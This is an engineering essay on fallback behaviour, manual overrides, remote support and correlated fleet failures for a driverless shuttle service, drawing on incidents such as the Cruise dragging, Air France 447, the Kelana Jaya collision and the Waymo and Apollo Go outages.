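| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 |

The other consequences were much larger. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

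Cruise had also recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change their software so that a car would stay still after an accident like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The shuttle fleet would drive up to 134 million miles a year, so at the same rate it could have between one and thirteen such crashes annually.

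The EU rules might not have prevented the dragging. After a traffic accident, they require the vehicle to aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and they require a check before it resumes normal operation. Cruise's pullover was a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition, so it would have come before the check. The vehicle could have passed even an earlier self-check, which would have relied on the sensing software that had lost track of the woman.

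The shuttle's degradation table therefore needs another row, for a collision in which the shuttle cannot identify or locate the object it hit. The shuttle should then stay put until a person has looked underneath it. The specifier will have to decide on a few exceptions, such as a shuttle standing on a railway line, before the software is written.

### How aircraft, drones and trains end a trip

A light aircraft can't stop in midair, so an automatic emergency system has to land it. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, starts when someone presses a button or when it detects that the pilot has stopped responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, and broadcasts its plan by radio. After landing, it brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine.

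Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure and landed near Denver. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, according to the aircraft's operator. Autoland had engaged by itself, and they chose to leave it in control. Stopping on the runway was safe because air traffic controllers could keep other aircraft away from it, whereas nobody can clear a city street for a shuttle in the same way.

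A drone's remote pilot may lose radio contact while everything on board still works. The lost-link procedure, which the operator programs before the flight, may have the drone circle until contact returns, fly back to its starting point, or land at a chosen site. In controlled airspace, air traffic controllers need to know the procedure so they can keep other traffic out of the way. The procedure can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link, and a software fault kept it from turning back as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. A self-driving shuttle depends less on its link, but it also needs a destination it can reach without further instructions.

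Driverless metro trains offer the closest model for the shuttle's refuge. Many of them run on to the next station after a fire or passenger alarm, because passengers can leave by the platform there and firefighters can reach them. Stopping between stations can be deadly. In Baku in 1995, a crewed metro train caught fire and stopped in a tunnel, and more than 280 people died. At 60 km/h, a train takes about a minute to reach a station a kilometre away, so traction power and control must survive the fire for at least that long. Metro signalling keeps the track ahead clear, but a shuttle may find a delivery van parked in its refuge. The operator should therefore reserve refuges where it can and give each shuttle an alternative.

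### Leaving the stopped state

Under the EU rules, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1, the 2024 international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, is stricter and always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. They found no detailed procedure for resuming operation in the EU, German, Swiss or US rules they examined.

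Their August 2026 paper starts with the cause of the stop. It lists nearly 30, in three groups:

- The vehicle can no longer drive properly within its operational design domain, for instance after a power failure, a lost radio link or sudden ice.
- It has reached the limits of that domain.
- Something has happened that the designers didn't consider, including strange behaviour by passengers.

The remote operator can then leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic, or have it limp to a better position. A vehicle stopped in a motorway lane should move promptly if it can. A vehicle on the hard shoulder may be safer staying there, even after the fault has cleared, because it would have to join fast traffic from a standstill. The operator has more time on city streets because the speed differences are smaller.

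Moving a stopped vehicle adds risks. The operator's connection may drop halfway, the original fault may make the vehicle swerve, and drivers who have got used to it standing still may not expect it to start. The EU rules allow a remote operator to request a move to a nearby place at up to 6 km/h, with the automation still driving. Covering 50 metres at that speed takes 30 seconds, during which a shuttle with one working brake unit has no backup.

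National rules differ on who may help. In Germany, the remote supervisor can suggest an alternative manoeuvre if the vehicle sends a request for one. In Switzerland, if the automation cannot leave the stopped state by itself, only a driver on site may move the vehicle. A shuttle operator working in both countries would need different staffing for the same fault.

Kröger and Brettin tested their approach on five causes with up to eight knowledgeable participants in two sessions. For each cause, they drew a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether backup power was available. In most cases the vehicle could start its manoeuvre and stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its design limits. Many branches ended with the vehicle returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes with part of its automation still defective. The trees help designers find missing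 procedures, but they can't show which option is safest because they don't include probabilities. The paper covers only private cars, and Kröger and Brettin note that several fleet vehicles stopping together might not fit at the roadside.

For the shuttle, a release procedure based on these findings could have five steps:

1. The remote operator identifies the cause from the fault record and the cameras.
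2. Someone confirms that nobody is underneath or in contact with the shuttle. After a collision, that person must be on the spot.
3. The shuttle tests its brakes and steering while standing still.
4. The operator compares the risk of staying with the risk of moving, including a second failure on the way.
5. The operator approves one movement to a named place, and the shuttle stops again if the connection drops or another fault appears.

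Sometimes both staying and moving will carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that designers should then reconsider the operational design domain and keep vehicles off roads where they could not stop acceptably, even if they can drive there well. For the shuttle, this could mean closing a long bridge without a hard shoulder to the fleet. This rule limits where the shuttle can run, but it is better than asking an operator to choose between two bad options while traffic approaches.

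Firefighters and police also need protection from a restart. The British guidance for first responders, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), says operators should train responders to prevent sudden vehicle movement. It also suggests that responders plan how to reach the operator to have a vehicle stopped remotely or placed under manual control. A shuttle with a firefighter underneath must stay still even if its self-checks pass and its remote operator believes the road is clear.

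## Giving people on board or nearby a way to take control

A firefighter needs a stopped shuttle to stay still, a passenger who smells smoke needs a moving one to stop, and a technician may have to drive a broken one off a level crossing. Engineers call the controls for all these tasks manual overrides, but they have three different functions: stopping the machine, taking control of it and changing its instructions.

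### Three kinds of override

For each function, the specifier has to decide who may use it, when it has priority over the automation, and what happens when the person lets go. For the shuttle, the answers might look like this:

| Override | Who may use it | When it has priority | When the person lets go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Passengers, police, firefighters, staff | In every mode, including manual control | The shuttle stays stopped until staff reset it |
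| Take over control | A trained technician with a key, beside the shuttle | Only from a standstill, at up to 6 km/h | The shuttle brakes at once |
| Change instructions | Passengers for their destination, police and staff for routes | When the automation can comply safely | The last accepted instruction stands |

Many people need access to the stop control, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a missed one, but very few should be able to take over the driving. The rule that the shuttle brakes when the technician lets go comes from industrial machinery, and it means the shuttle stops if the technician trips and drops the controller. Under the machinery rules of the European Union (2026), controls that can cause dangerous movement must generally return to neutral when released. A self-propelled machine whose driver walks beside it may move only while the driver keeps operating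 the control.

The technician and the driving software must never steer at the same time. The European Commission's guide to the older machinery directive explains that the selected operating mode must override every other mode except the emergency stop. Turning the technician's key should therefore lock out the driving software and the remote staff but leave the stop buttons working.

When a person changes the instructions, the automation still does the driving. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, makes a related distinction between withdrawing a machine's authority and physically stopping it, and treats the decision to stop as a separate risk decision. If the operator discovers that a shuttle has missed an inspection, the operator can bar it from taking new passengers but let it finish its trip, because stopping it in traffic might be more dangerous than the missed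 inspection.

### Emergency stops and the power supply

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out how an emergency stop should work. A single human action must trigger it, at any time and in any mode. The stop overrides everything else the machine is doing, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression. It holds until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The design must also let people press the button without first considering the consequences.

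That last requirement is difficult to meet on a road, where the person pressing the button may not know that the shuttle is on a level crossing. The shuttle should instead be programmed to brake immediately except in a few places listed in advance, where it should first drive clear. Train drivers on German lines with long tunnels can similarly suppress a passenger's emergency brake until the train is out of the tunnel.

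IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 immediately cuts power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine.
- Category 1 uses that power to make a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 makes a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

Emergency stops generally use Category 0 or 1, both of which cut the machine's power. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, the standard allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine monitors whether it stays still. This monitoring matters because a control fault could make a powered machine move again.

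Category 0 suits a conveyor belt, but on the shuttle it would disable the motors that steer and the units that build brake pressure. If only drag slowed the shuttle, at perhaps 0.15 metres per second squared, it would roll about 750 metres from full speed with nobody steering. Springs could clamp the brakes on when the power failed, much as the air brake stops a train, but a road vehicle with locked front wheels can't steer and has no rails to guide it. European machinery law exempts travel from its general stopping rules and requires a machine with power steering to remain steerable until it stops if the steering loses power.

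The shuttle therefore needs a Category 1 emergency stop, in which the shuttle brakes with its steering still powered, applies a parking brake that holds without electricity, and then cuts power to the drive motors. The sensors, lights, radio and event recorder stay on, since they aren't actuators. The button should connect to the separate braking device as well as the main computers, so it still works if the computers have caused the emergency.

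Walking robots have a harder problem, because they need power even to stand still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a small work cell built around a humanoid robot, with a light curtain across the open side and an emergency-stop button. The team could use established methods to assess the equipment that detects a person and issues the stop command. In a conventional Siemens design, two power switches then cut off the machine. Cutting power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, possibly onto someone, so this robot has to stop and keep its balance. The balancing software runs on a computer without a safety rating, and Ding and colleagues do not claim certification for the whole chain. The shuttle is stable once it has stopped, but it too needs working control software or a reliable backup during the seconds of braking.

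If each shuttle carries 100 passengers a day and one passenger in 100,000 presses the button by mistake or for fun, the fleet will make one needless emergency stop every day. A cover over the button would help, as would an ordinary request button for passengers who just want to get off.

### Why people make poor standby controllers

Taking over the driving is much harder than pressing a button. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from process plants and flight decks to explain why people are bad at taking over. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, which often includes taking over when the automation fails. But skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may overcorrect like a beginner and make the process swing back and forth. The operator also needs more skill than usual, because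 something has already gone wrong by the time they take over.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act immediately has no such picture. Watching continuously doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Legal duties of human oversight, like the one in the EU AI Act, don't remove these limits.

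Bainbridge concluded that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised in a realistic simulator. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job.

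Air France flight 447 shows how a professional crew can fail when it has to take control. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

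The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, even though the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there.

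The crew also briefly competed for control. The two sidesticks on an A330 move independently, and each has a button that gives it priority. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the second co-pilot took priority, and the first took it back almost at once. Neither announced the change. Any machine with two sets of controls therefore needs to show both operators which of them has control.

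*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply to Bainbridge, argues that variability in human performance is an indispensable asset that designers too often treat as a liability. Qantas flight 72 supports this view. After false sensor data threw the aircraft into two dives, its pilots landed it safely in a situation they had not rehearsed. But they were experienced, already in their seats and high enough to have time to recover. Even with trained astronauts aboard, a crewed spacecraft must be able to perform its most critical functions by itself if the crew is unavailable or incapacitated, according to NASA's *HR-39*.

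### How long a driver needs

Car drivers usually have less time than pilots to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car on a motorway when nothing was wrong, sometimes while watching the system and sometimes while reading a newspaper. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 miles per hour, the car would travel 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. Drivers took longer when they were reading, and their times varied more.

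These times may overstate how long drivers would take in an emergency, because nothing in the test forced them to hurry. But the test was also easy in one way, because requests came every 30 to 45 seconds and nobody had time to fall asleep or forget that the car might need them.

Studies of urgent takeovers usually report shorter times. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. One earlier analysis they cite covered 520 takeover cases and found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

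An average takeover time doesn't show how long slow drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Liang and colleagues also count a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees, which a driver can do before understanding what is happening. They therefore recommend adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. In the experiments they compared, the recommended total ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. Drivers may mistake a much longer warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

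UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, gives the driver ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. The car may not begin its own stop sooner unless it has a severe failure. Ten seconds fits the experimental recommendations reasonably well, although the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took more than 25 seconds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and must drive itself safely throughout.

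Missing the deadline should lead only to an unplanned stop. A driver who grabs the wheel in time but hasn't noticed the lorry alongside may be in greater danger. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the new UN rules to address this. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposals, a user would count as ready to drive only when all of these conditions are met:

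- The user is in a physical position to operate the controls.
- The user is looking at what matters for driving, though the gaze may move between several relevant areas instead of staying on one.
- The user has shown an appropriate response to the handover.

The vehicle would also switch off any films or games it had offered during automated driving. It would reduce its own control gradually and could take back full control if the person drove unsafely. If there was too little time for a handover, it would go straight to a minimal risk condition.

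These changes would make handovers safer because the vehicle would check the driver's behaviour instead of just waiting for a hand on the wheel. However, they would require the automation to keep working throughout the handover, so they can't help after a fault that disables it. They also wouldn't help the shuttle's passengers, who have no driving controls and may not know how to drive.

### Who has the last word

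If the automation can take control back from a driver, someone has to decide whose command prevails when they disagree. Airbus and Boeing have made different choices. The computers on Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft normally enforce hard limits, so the aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees, exceed its design load or fly slowly enough to stall, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Its controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

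The argument for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot react at once without causing a new emergency. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make. Without this protection, a pilot trying to clear the mountain has to judge by feel how far to pull before the aircraft stalls.

Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that designers didn't foresee. Its supporters often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that rolled over and dived about 30,000 feet in 1985 after an engine lost power. The crew pulled out of the dive at around five times gravity, twice the design limit. The aircraft was bent but landed safely. A supporter of hard limits could reply that they might have stopped the roll before the dive began.

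Hard limits depend on reliable data. On Qantas flight 72, false readings led the computers to push the nose down, and the captain's first pull on the sidestick seemed to have no effect. On Air France flight 447, the limits stopped working when the airspeed data failed, which was when an unpractised pilot most needed them. The 737 MAX had the opposite weakness. Its pilots could overrule the automatic trim, but not all of them did so in time.

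Hard limits suit the shuttle better, because the person overriding it will be moving it at walking pace and can nearly always stop. The technician's controller should enforce the 6 km/h limit and prevent the shuttle from driving into a detected person. Even UN Regulation No. 157, written for cars with a driver, allows the automation to reduce or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. But the technician needs to be able to move the shuttle when a faulty sensor reports a person who isn't there. One solution is a second button that permits a few metres of movement at an even lower speed while a colleague watches the path. The stop function should remain available throughout.

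### A driverless train under manual control

The Kelana Jaya line in Kuala Lumpur normally runs without drivers. On 24 May 2021, a train malfunctioned in a tunnel after both of its onboard control and communication units went offline. A staff member boarded the empty train to drive it manually to a point where it could return to automatic operation. It collided with a train carrying 213 passengers, 47 of whom were seriously injured, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021).

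The investigation committee found mistakes on the empty train, which was being driven manually, and in the control centre. The driver did not follow the procedure for reporting the train's position by track section, and drove in the wrong direction. The Star's *LRT crash* (2021) attributes the wrong direction to missed procedures. Controllers had been holding the passenger train at a station and had reserved a route for the empty train. They then lifted the reservation and let the passenger train leave without checking that the empty train was safely back in automatic operation. The passenger train had received incorrect information that the empty train had gone.

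Automation normally prevents such collisions by tracking the trains and keeping them apart. Under manual control, staff relied instead on radio reports and procedures that they rarely need on a driverless line. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills therefore applies to the control centre as well as to the driver. The committee recommended assigning two people to each manually driven train, one of them as a safety officer, and regularly auditing the manual procedures. It also called for better electronic detection of trains that have stopped communicating, which would reduce the reliance on people remembering to report.

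The shuttles have an advantage because they can detect a manually driven shuttle with their own sensors even if its radio is dead. Taking over should still disable as few protections as possible. The obstacle checker and the stop buttons should keep working during manual control, and the recorder should log each change of mode. The shuttle should return to automatic operation only after a self-check and confirmation from the technician, never because a remote operator assumes the technician has finished.

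### Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals

Some manufacturers have removed the driver's controls. Zoox, which Amazon owns, has carried passengers in Las Vegas since September 2025 in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo's converted cars still have both.

Keeping the controls lets a technician or police officer drive a stranded vehicle away at normal speed. It also lets the manufacturer use an ordinary car and test it with a driver on board. But a passenger could grab the wheel, and a designer might count on a human response that no one will provide. For the shuttle, the takeover evidence supports leaving the controls out, because no untrained passenger will diagnose a fault and steer around a hazard in a second or two. Without them, though, a shuttle whose technician is an hour away may block a street for that hour unless staff can get it moving remotely.

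Removing the steering wheel from a shuttle increases the need for other controls. Passengers need a stop button, a way to talk to staff, and door releases that work mechanically after a total power failure, because a fire could otherwise trap everyone inside. If someone pulls a release while the shuttle is moving, the shuttle should brake first and open the door once it has almost stopped.

Firefighters need to open the doors from outside and to know that the shuttle won't move. A control behind a marked panel could apply the parking brake, disable the drive motors and switch on a light that shows the shuttle is immobilized. Electric vehicles also need a way to isolate the high-voltage battery. That cut-off should leave the low-voltage supply running so that the lights, intercom and recorder keep working. Recovery crews need a separate way to release the brakes, with a warning to secure the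 wheels first, because a shuttle on a hill would otherwise roll away.

An attacker could also use an outside stop control to trap passengers. A locked panel makes this harder but can delay a rescuer who has no key. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone request a stop from outside, but require a key carried by local emergency services to lock the shuttle in place. Staff should see every use of either control immediately and be able to speak to the people inside.

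Police officers mostly need to give the shuttle new instructions. Under guidance that Britain proposed in April 2026 for the UN rules, automated vehicles would need ways to detect and respond to such instructions (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For example, officers might use lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs to tell a vehicle to pull over, give way or avoid a particular road. Manufacturers could also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive. Since the shuttle has no seat for an officer, it must understand the instruction itself or get help from the operations centre.

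The shuttle may also have to judge whether the person is really a police officer. Obeying a false order to pull over usually does little harm, so the shuttle can comply first and let staff check afterwards. But staff should confirm an order to cross a red light or enter a closed road before the shuttle obeys it. US regulators have not yet settled their advice on such encounters. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has listed emergency responders as a possible chapter of its new voluntary guidance and is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027.

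## Backing up a fleet with remote staff

A shuttle that sends a request to the operations centre to confirm a police officer's order needs a working radio link and a staff member free to answer. Both are usually available for a single shuttle, but may not be when several hundred send requests within a few minutes. The event that prompted the requests may also have cut the link.

### Four kinds of remote support

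Regulators are still settling what to call this help. The draft UN rules referred to remote support 19 times but defined only remote termination, according to an April 2026 proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The draft also uses both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", which were never meant to differ, according to a later proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

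A British paper of 5 October 2026 sorts the terms into four categories, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The table adds what each kind requires in practice.

| Kind | What remote staff do | What the link must carry | What the vehicle does if the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disable the automation until someone lifts the order | One short message, which must arrive and must be genuine | Keeps to any order already received, and limits how long it drives out of contact |
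| Remote fleet management | Watch the vehicles without driving them | Position and fault reports, which can be some seconds late | Carries on with its trip for a limited time |
| Remote assistance | Give information while the automation drives | Camera images and short replies, with a delay of a few seconds | Manages without the answer or reaches a minimal risk condition |
| Remote driving | Perform the driving task | Continuous video and control signals, with a delay of a fraction of a second | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre at once, using onboard sensors |

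Another British paper lists remote termination among the reasons for a mitigated risk condition, so a moving vehicle that receives the order has to find somewhere to stop instead of cutting its power. The shuttle must store the order in memory that survives a restart, or a technician who switches the power off and on will cancel it by accident. A shuttle without a network connection cannot receive the order. Its degradation table allows five minutes of driving in that state, so it could travel another 4.5 kilometres at full speed after staff ban it.

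Delays matter more in remote driving than in remote assistance. If an adviser answers three seconds later, the passengers usually lose three seconds. If a remote driver's pictures and commands take 0.3 seconds in total, a vehicle at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres before it responds to what the driver saw. At 6 km/h it travels half a metre. BSI's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for driverless vehicles on predefined routes, includes remote driving only under very limited conditions. The EU regulation forbids it for the shuttles, so their staff can provide only the other three kinds of support.

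### When the link drops

No operator can guarantee the link between a vehicle and its remote staff. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a vehicle with modems for several networks depends on masts that its manufacturer does not control and on how busy those masts are.

The paper examines a common plan for getting automated vehicles through roadworks. When the automation reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the vehicle alerts a remote operator, who guides or drives it through before the automation takes over again. If the link fails partway, something on board has to stop the vehicle safely among the workers and cones. The plan relies on the automation to do this, even though it was not designed to handle ordinary driving in roadworks.

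Braking in a straight line is a poor fallback when a remotely driven vehicle loses its link. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated this on an urban road with another vehicle behind. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the manoeuvre unsafe. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remotely operated vehicles, also describes a straight-line stop as unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. It requires the vehicle to be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own when the link fails. Germany's new regulation on remotely driven vehicles also requires such a manoeuvre, but doesn't specify its design in detail.

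Brettin and colleagues propose using remote support only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the link, preferably with a system built solely for that purpose. Other researchers have suggested choosing routes with good network coverage, or keeping a clear corridor ahead that is long enough to brake in, and an operator can combine these measures with Brettin's rule. Under that rule, safety no longer depends on the link, so the supplier doesn't have to claim an automotive integrity level for somebody else's mobile network.

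The disadvantage is that remote staff can no longer take a vehicle through every place the automation cannot handle. The paper also leaves open how to build the stopping system, which must work in the conditions that the automation could not handle. The stopping system has less to do, though, because it only has to find one acceptable place to stop. For the shuttles, staff could approve a path around a parked lorry, but not through 200 metres of roadworks unless the shuttle could stop acceptably at any point along the way. Otherwise the shuttle should wait outside the roadworks or take another route.

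The British paper from October raises the possibility of new UN requirements for what a vehicle does when it does not get the remote support it expects. They would cover both a broken link and a working link with no staff free to respond.

### How many people a thousand shuttles need

Suppose each shuttle needs help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. A thousand shuttles then create 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps about eight people busy. Requests don't arrive evenly, so some will wait even with a staff of ten. If requests arrive at random and their handling times follow an exponential distribution, the Erlang formula that call centres use predicts that nearly half will wait, and that those will wait 18 seconds on average. With 14 people, only about one request in 20 waits, for about five seconds on average.

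If something unusual happens across the city and each shuttle sends ten requests an hour, answering them would take about 83 people. Ten people can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so the backlog would grow by 8,800 an hour.

The queue cannot grow at that pace for long, because a shuttle that is already waiting for help sends no new requests. If every shuttle stands still while it waits, the fleet soon settles into a steady state in which staff release 1,200 shuttles an hour and each drives for about six minutes before it needs help again. At any moment, 120 shuttles are moving, staff are helping ten, and the other 870 are waiting about 43 minutes each. Half the fleet would be standing still within about five minutes of the start.

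### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car first requested confirmation of its choice from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

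Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 people had already taken. The changes it listed did not include more remote staff.

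Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the length of the delays. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the company should explain in more detail what happened, including what it does not yet know. Smith also suggests other possible causes. The power cut might have disabled the mobile links, or the cars might have rejected the staff's suggestions. Waymo, like others in the industry, might also have had a poor system for ranking and assigning requests when there were too many to answer.

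The order in which staff answer requests can matter as much as the number of staff. Images from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If one shuttle in a junction is holding up five behind it, answering that shuttle first could free all six. Staff who take requests in order of arrival may first answer a shuttle that has no room to move. The shuttles' queue should therefore put danger first and blockages second, and drop outdated questions, such as one about a gap in traffic that has since closed.

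A Level 4 vehicle has to perform its own fallback. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks it is arguably Level 3. A buyer should ask a supplier where its vehicle waits and how long it can stay there.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The failure in Wuhan, China, was more abrupt. According to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads. Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026). In a video cited by Reuters (2026), a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries, although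 other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars.

How quickly stranded passengers got help depended on luck. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger stuck on an elevated ring road whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Another passenger reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button, while a third had to call more than 20 times.

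Officials have said very little about the cause. On 1 April the police gave "system failure" as a preliminary explanation and said they were still investigating. The next day, the city's transport bureau promised to publish its conclusions. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the changes it had made, and no fuller official account appears to have followed.

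The unofficial explanations conflict. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers rather than a fault in the driving software. An automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the reason. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, states without a source that the cars stopped where they were because they lost the link. Carscoops (2026) repeats an unnamed source's claim that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. The cars needed a better onboard fallback if the link failed, or Baidu needed a limit on how many cars one order could stop if its engineers gave the order. A specifier can't tell which explanation is true, so the shuttles need both safeguards.

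China probably suspended new permits after the Baidu outage, though the evidence comes from unnamed officials or industry figures. Bloomberg reported on 29 April, in an article carried in The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles. Companies could keep their existing services but could not add vehicles, start new tests or enter new cities. The ministries did not comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. By July some cities were issuing permits again, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. The carmaker Xpeng announced in October that it had received one for Guangzhou, as China Economic Review's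 *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports.

Apollo Go took longer to recover in Wuhan itself. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported in August that passengers could book cars again in three districts. But according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), city authorities said in late November that the cars were doing road tests in one district before a phased commercial return. The two reports are hard to reconcile, but both indicate that Baidu lost at least four months of service because of one evening's failure.

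### Why a fleet fails together

Aviation sets its failure limits for one aircraft at a time. If each of 1,000 airliners has a small, independent chance of losing its hydraulics, two failures in the same hour are very unlikely, so controllers and rescue crews can give each failure their full attention. Airliners share design faults, as the 737 MAX showed, but each has its own crew and doesn't need the airline's computers to stay in the air.

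Suppose, as before, that each of the fleet's 1,000 shuttles stops in its lane once in 1,000 hours and takes 20 minutes to clear. The fleet then has about one stop per hour of service, and a single recovery crew could handle most of them. Now add one server fault a year that stops every shuttle at once. The yearly number of stops rises by only a quarter, from 4,000 to 5,000, but even ten crews would need 33 hours to clear the streets after the fault. A failure rate per vehicle-hour is the same whether stops happen separately or all at once, so the specification also needs a limit on how many shuttles one cause may stop at the same time.

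Connected vehicles share many causes of failure. A map error can send every shuttle towards the same closed bridge. Careless design may leave shuttles unable to keep moving without the cloud service that assigns their trips. Software updates can spread a fault faster than anyone can respond. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

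Mobile networks that seem independent can fail together. In December 2018 an expired security certificate in Ericsson software disrupted service for customers of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan on the same day. A shuttle with modems for two networks could lose both if they share the faulty software. A blackout may also disable both networks if the masts' batteries run down, just when the shuttles need more help from remote staff because traffic signals are dark.

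### Limiting how far a fault can spread

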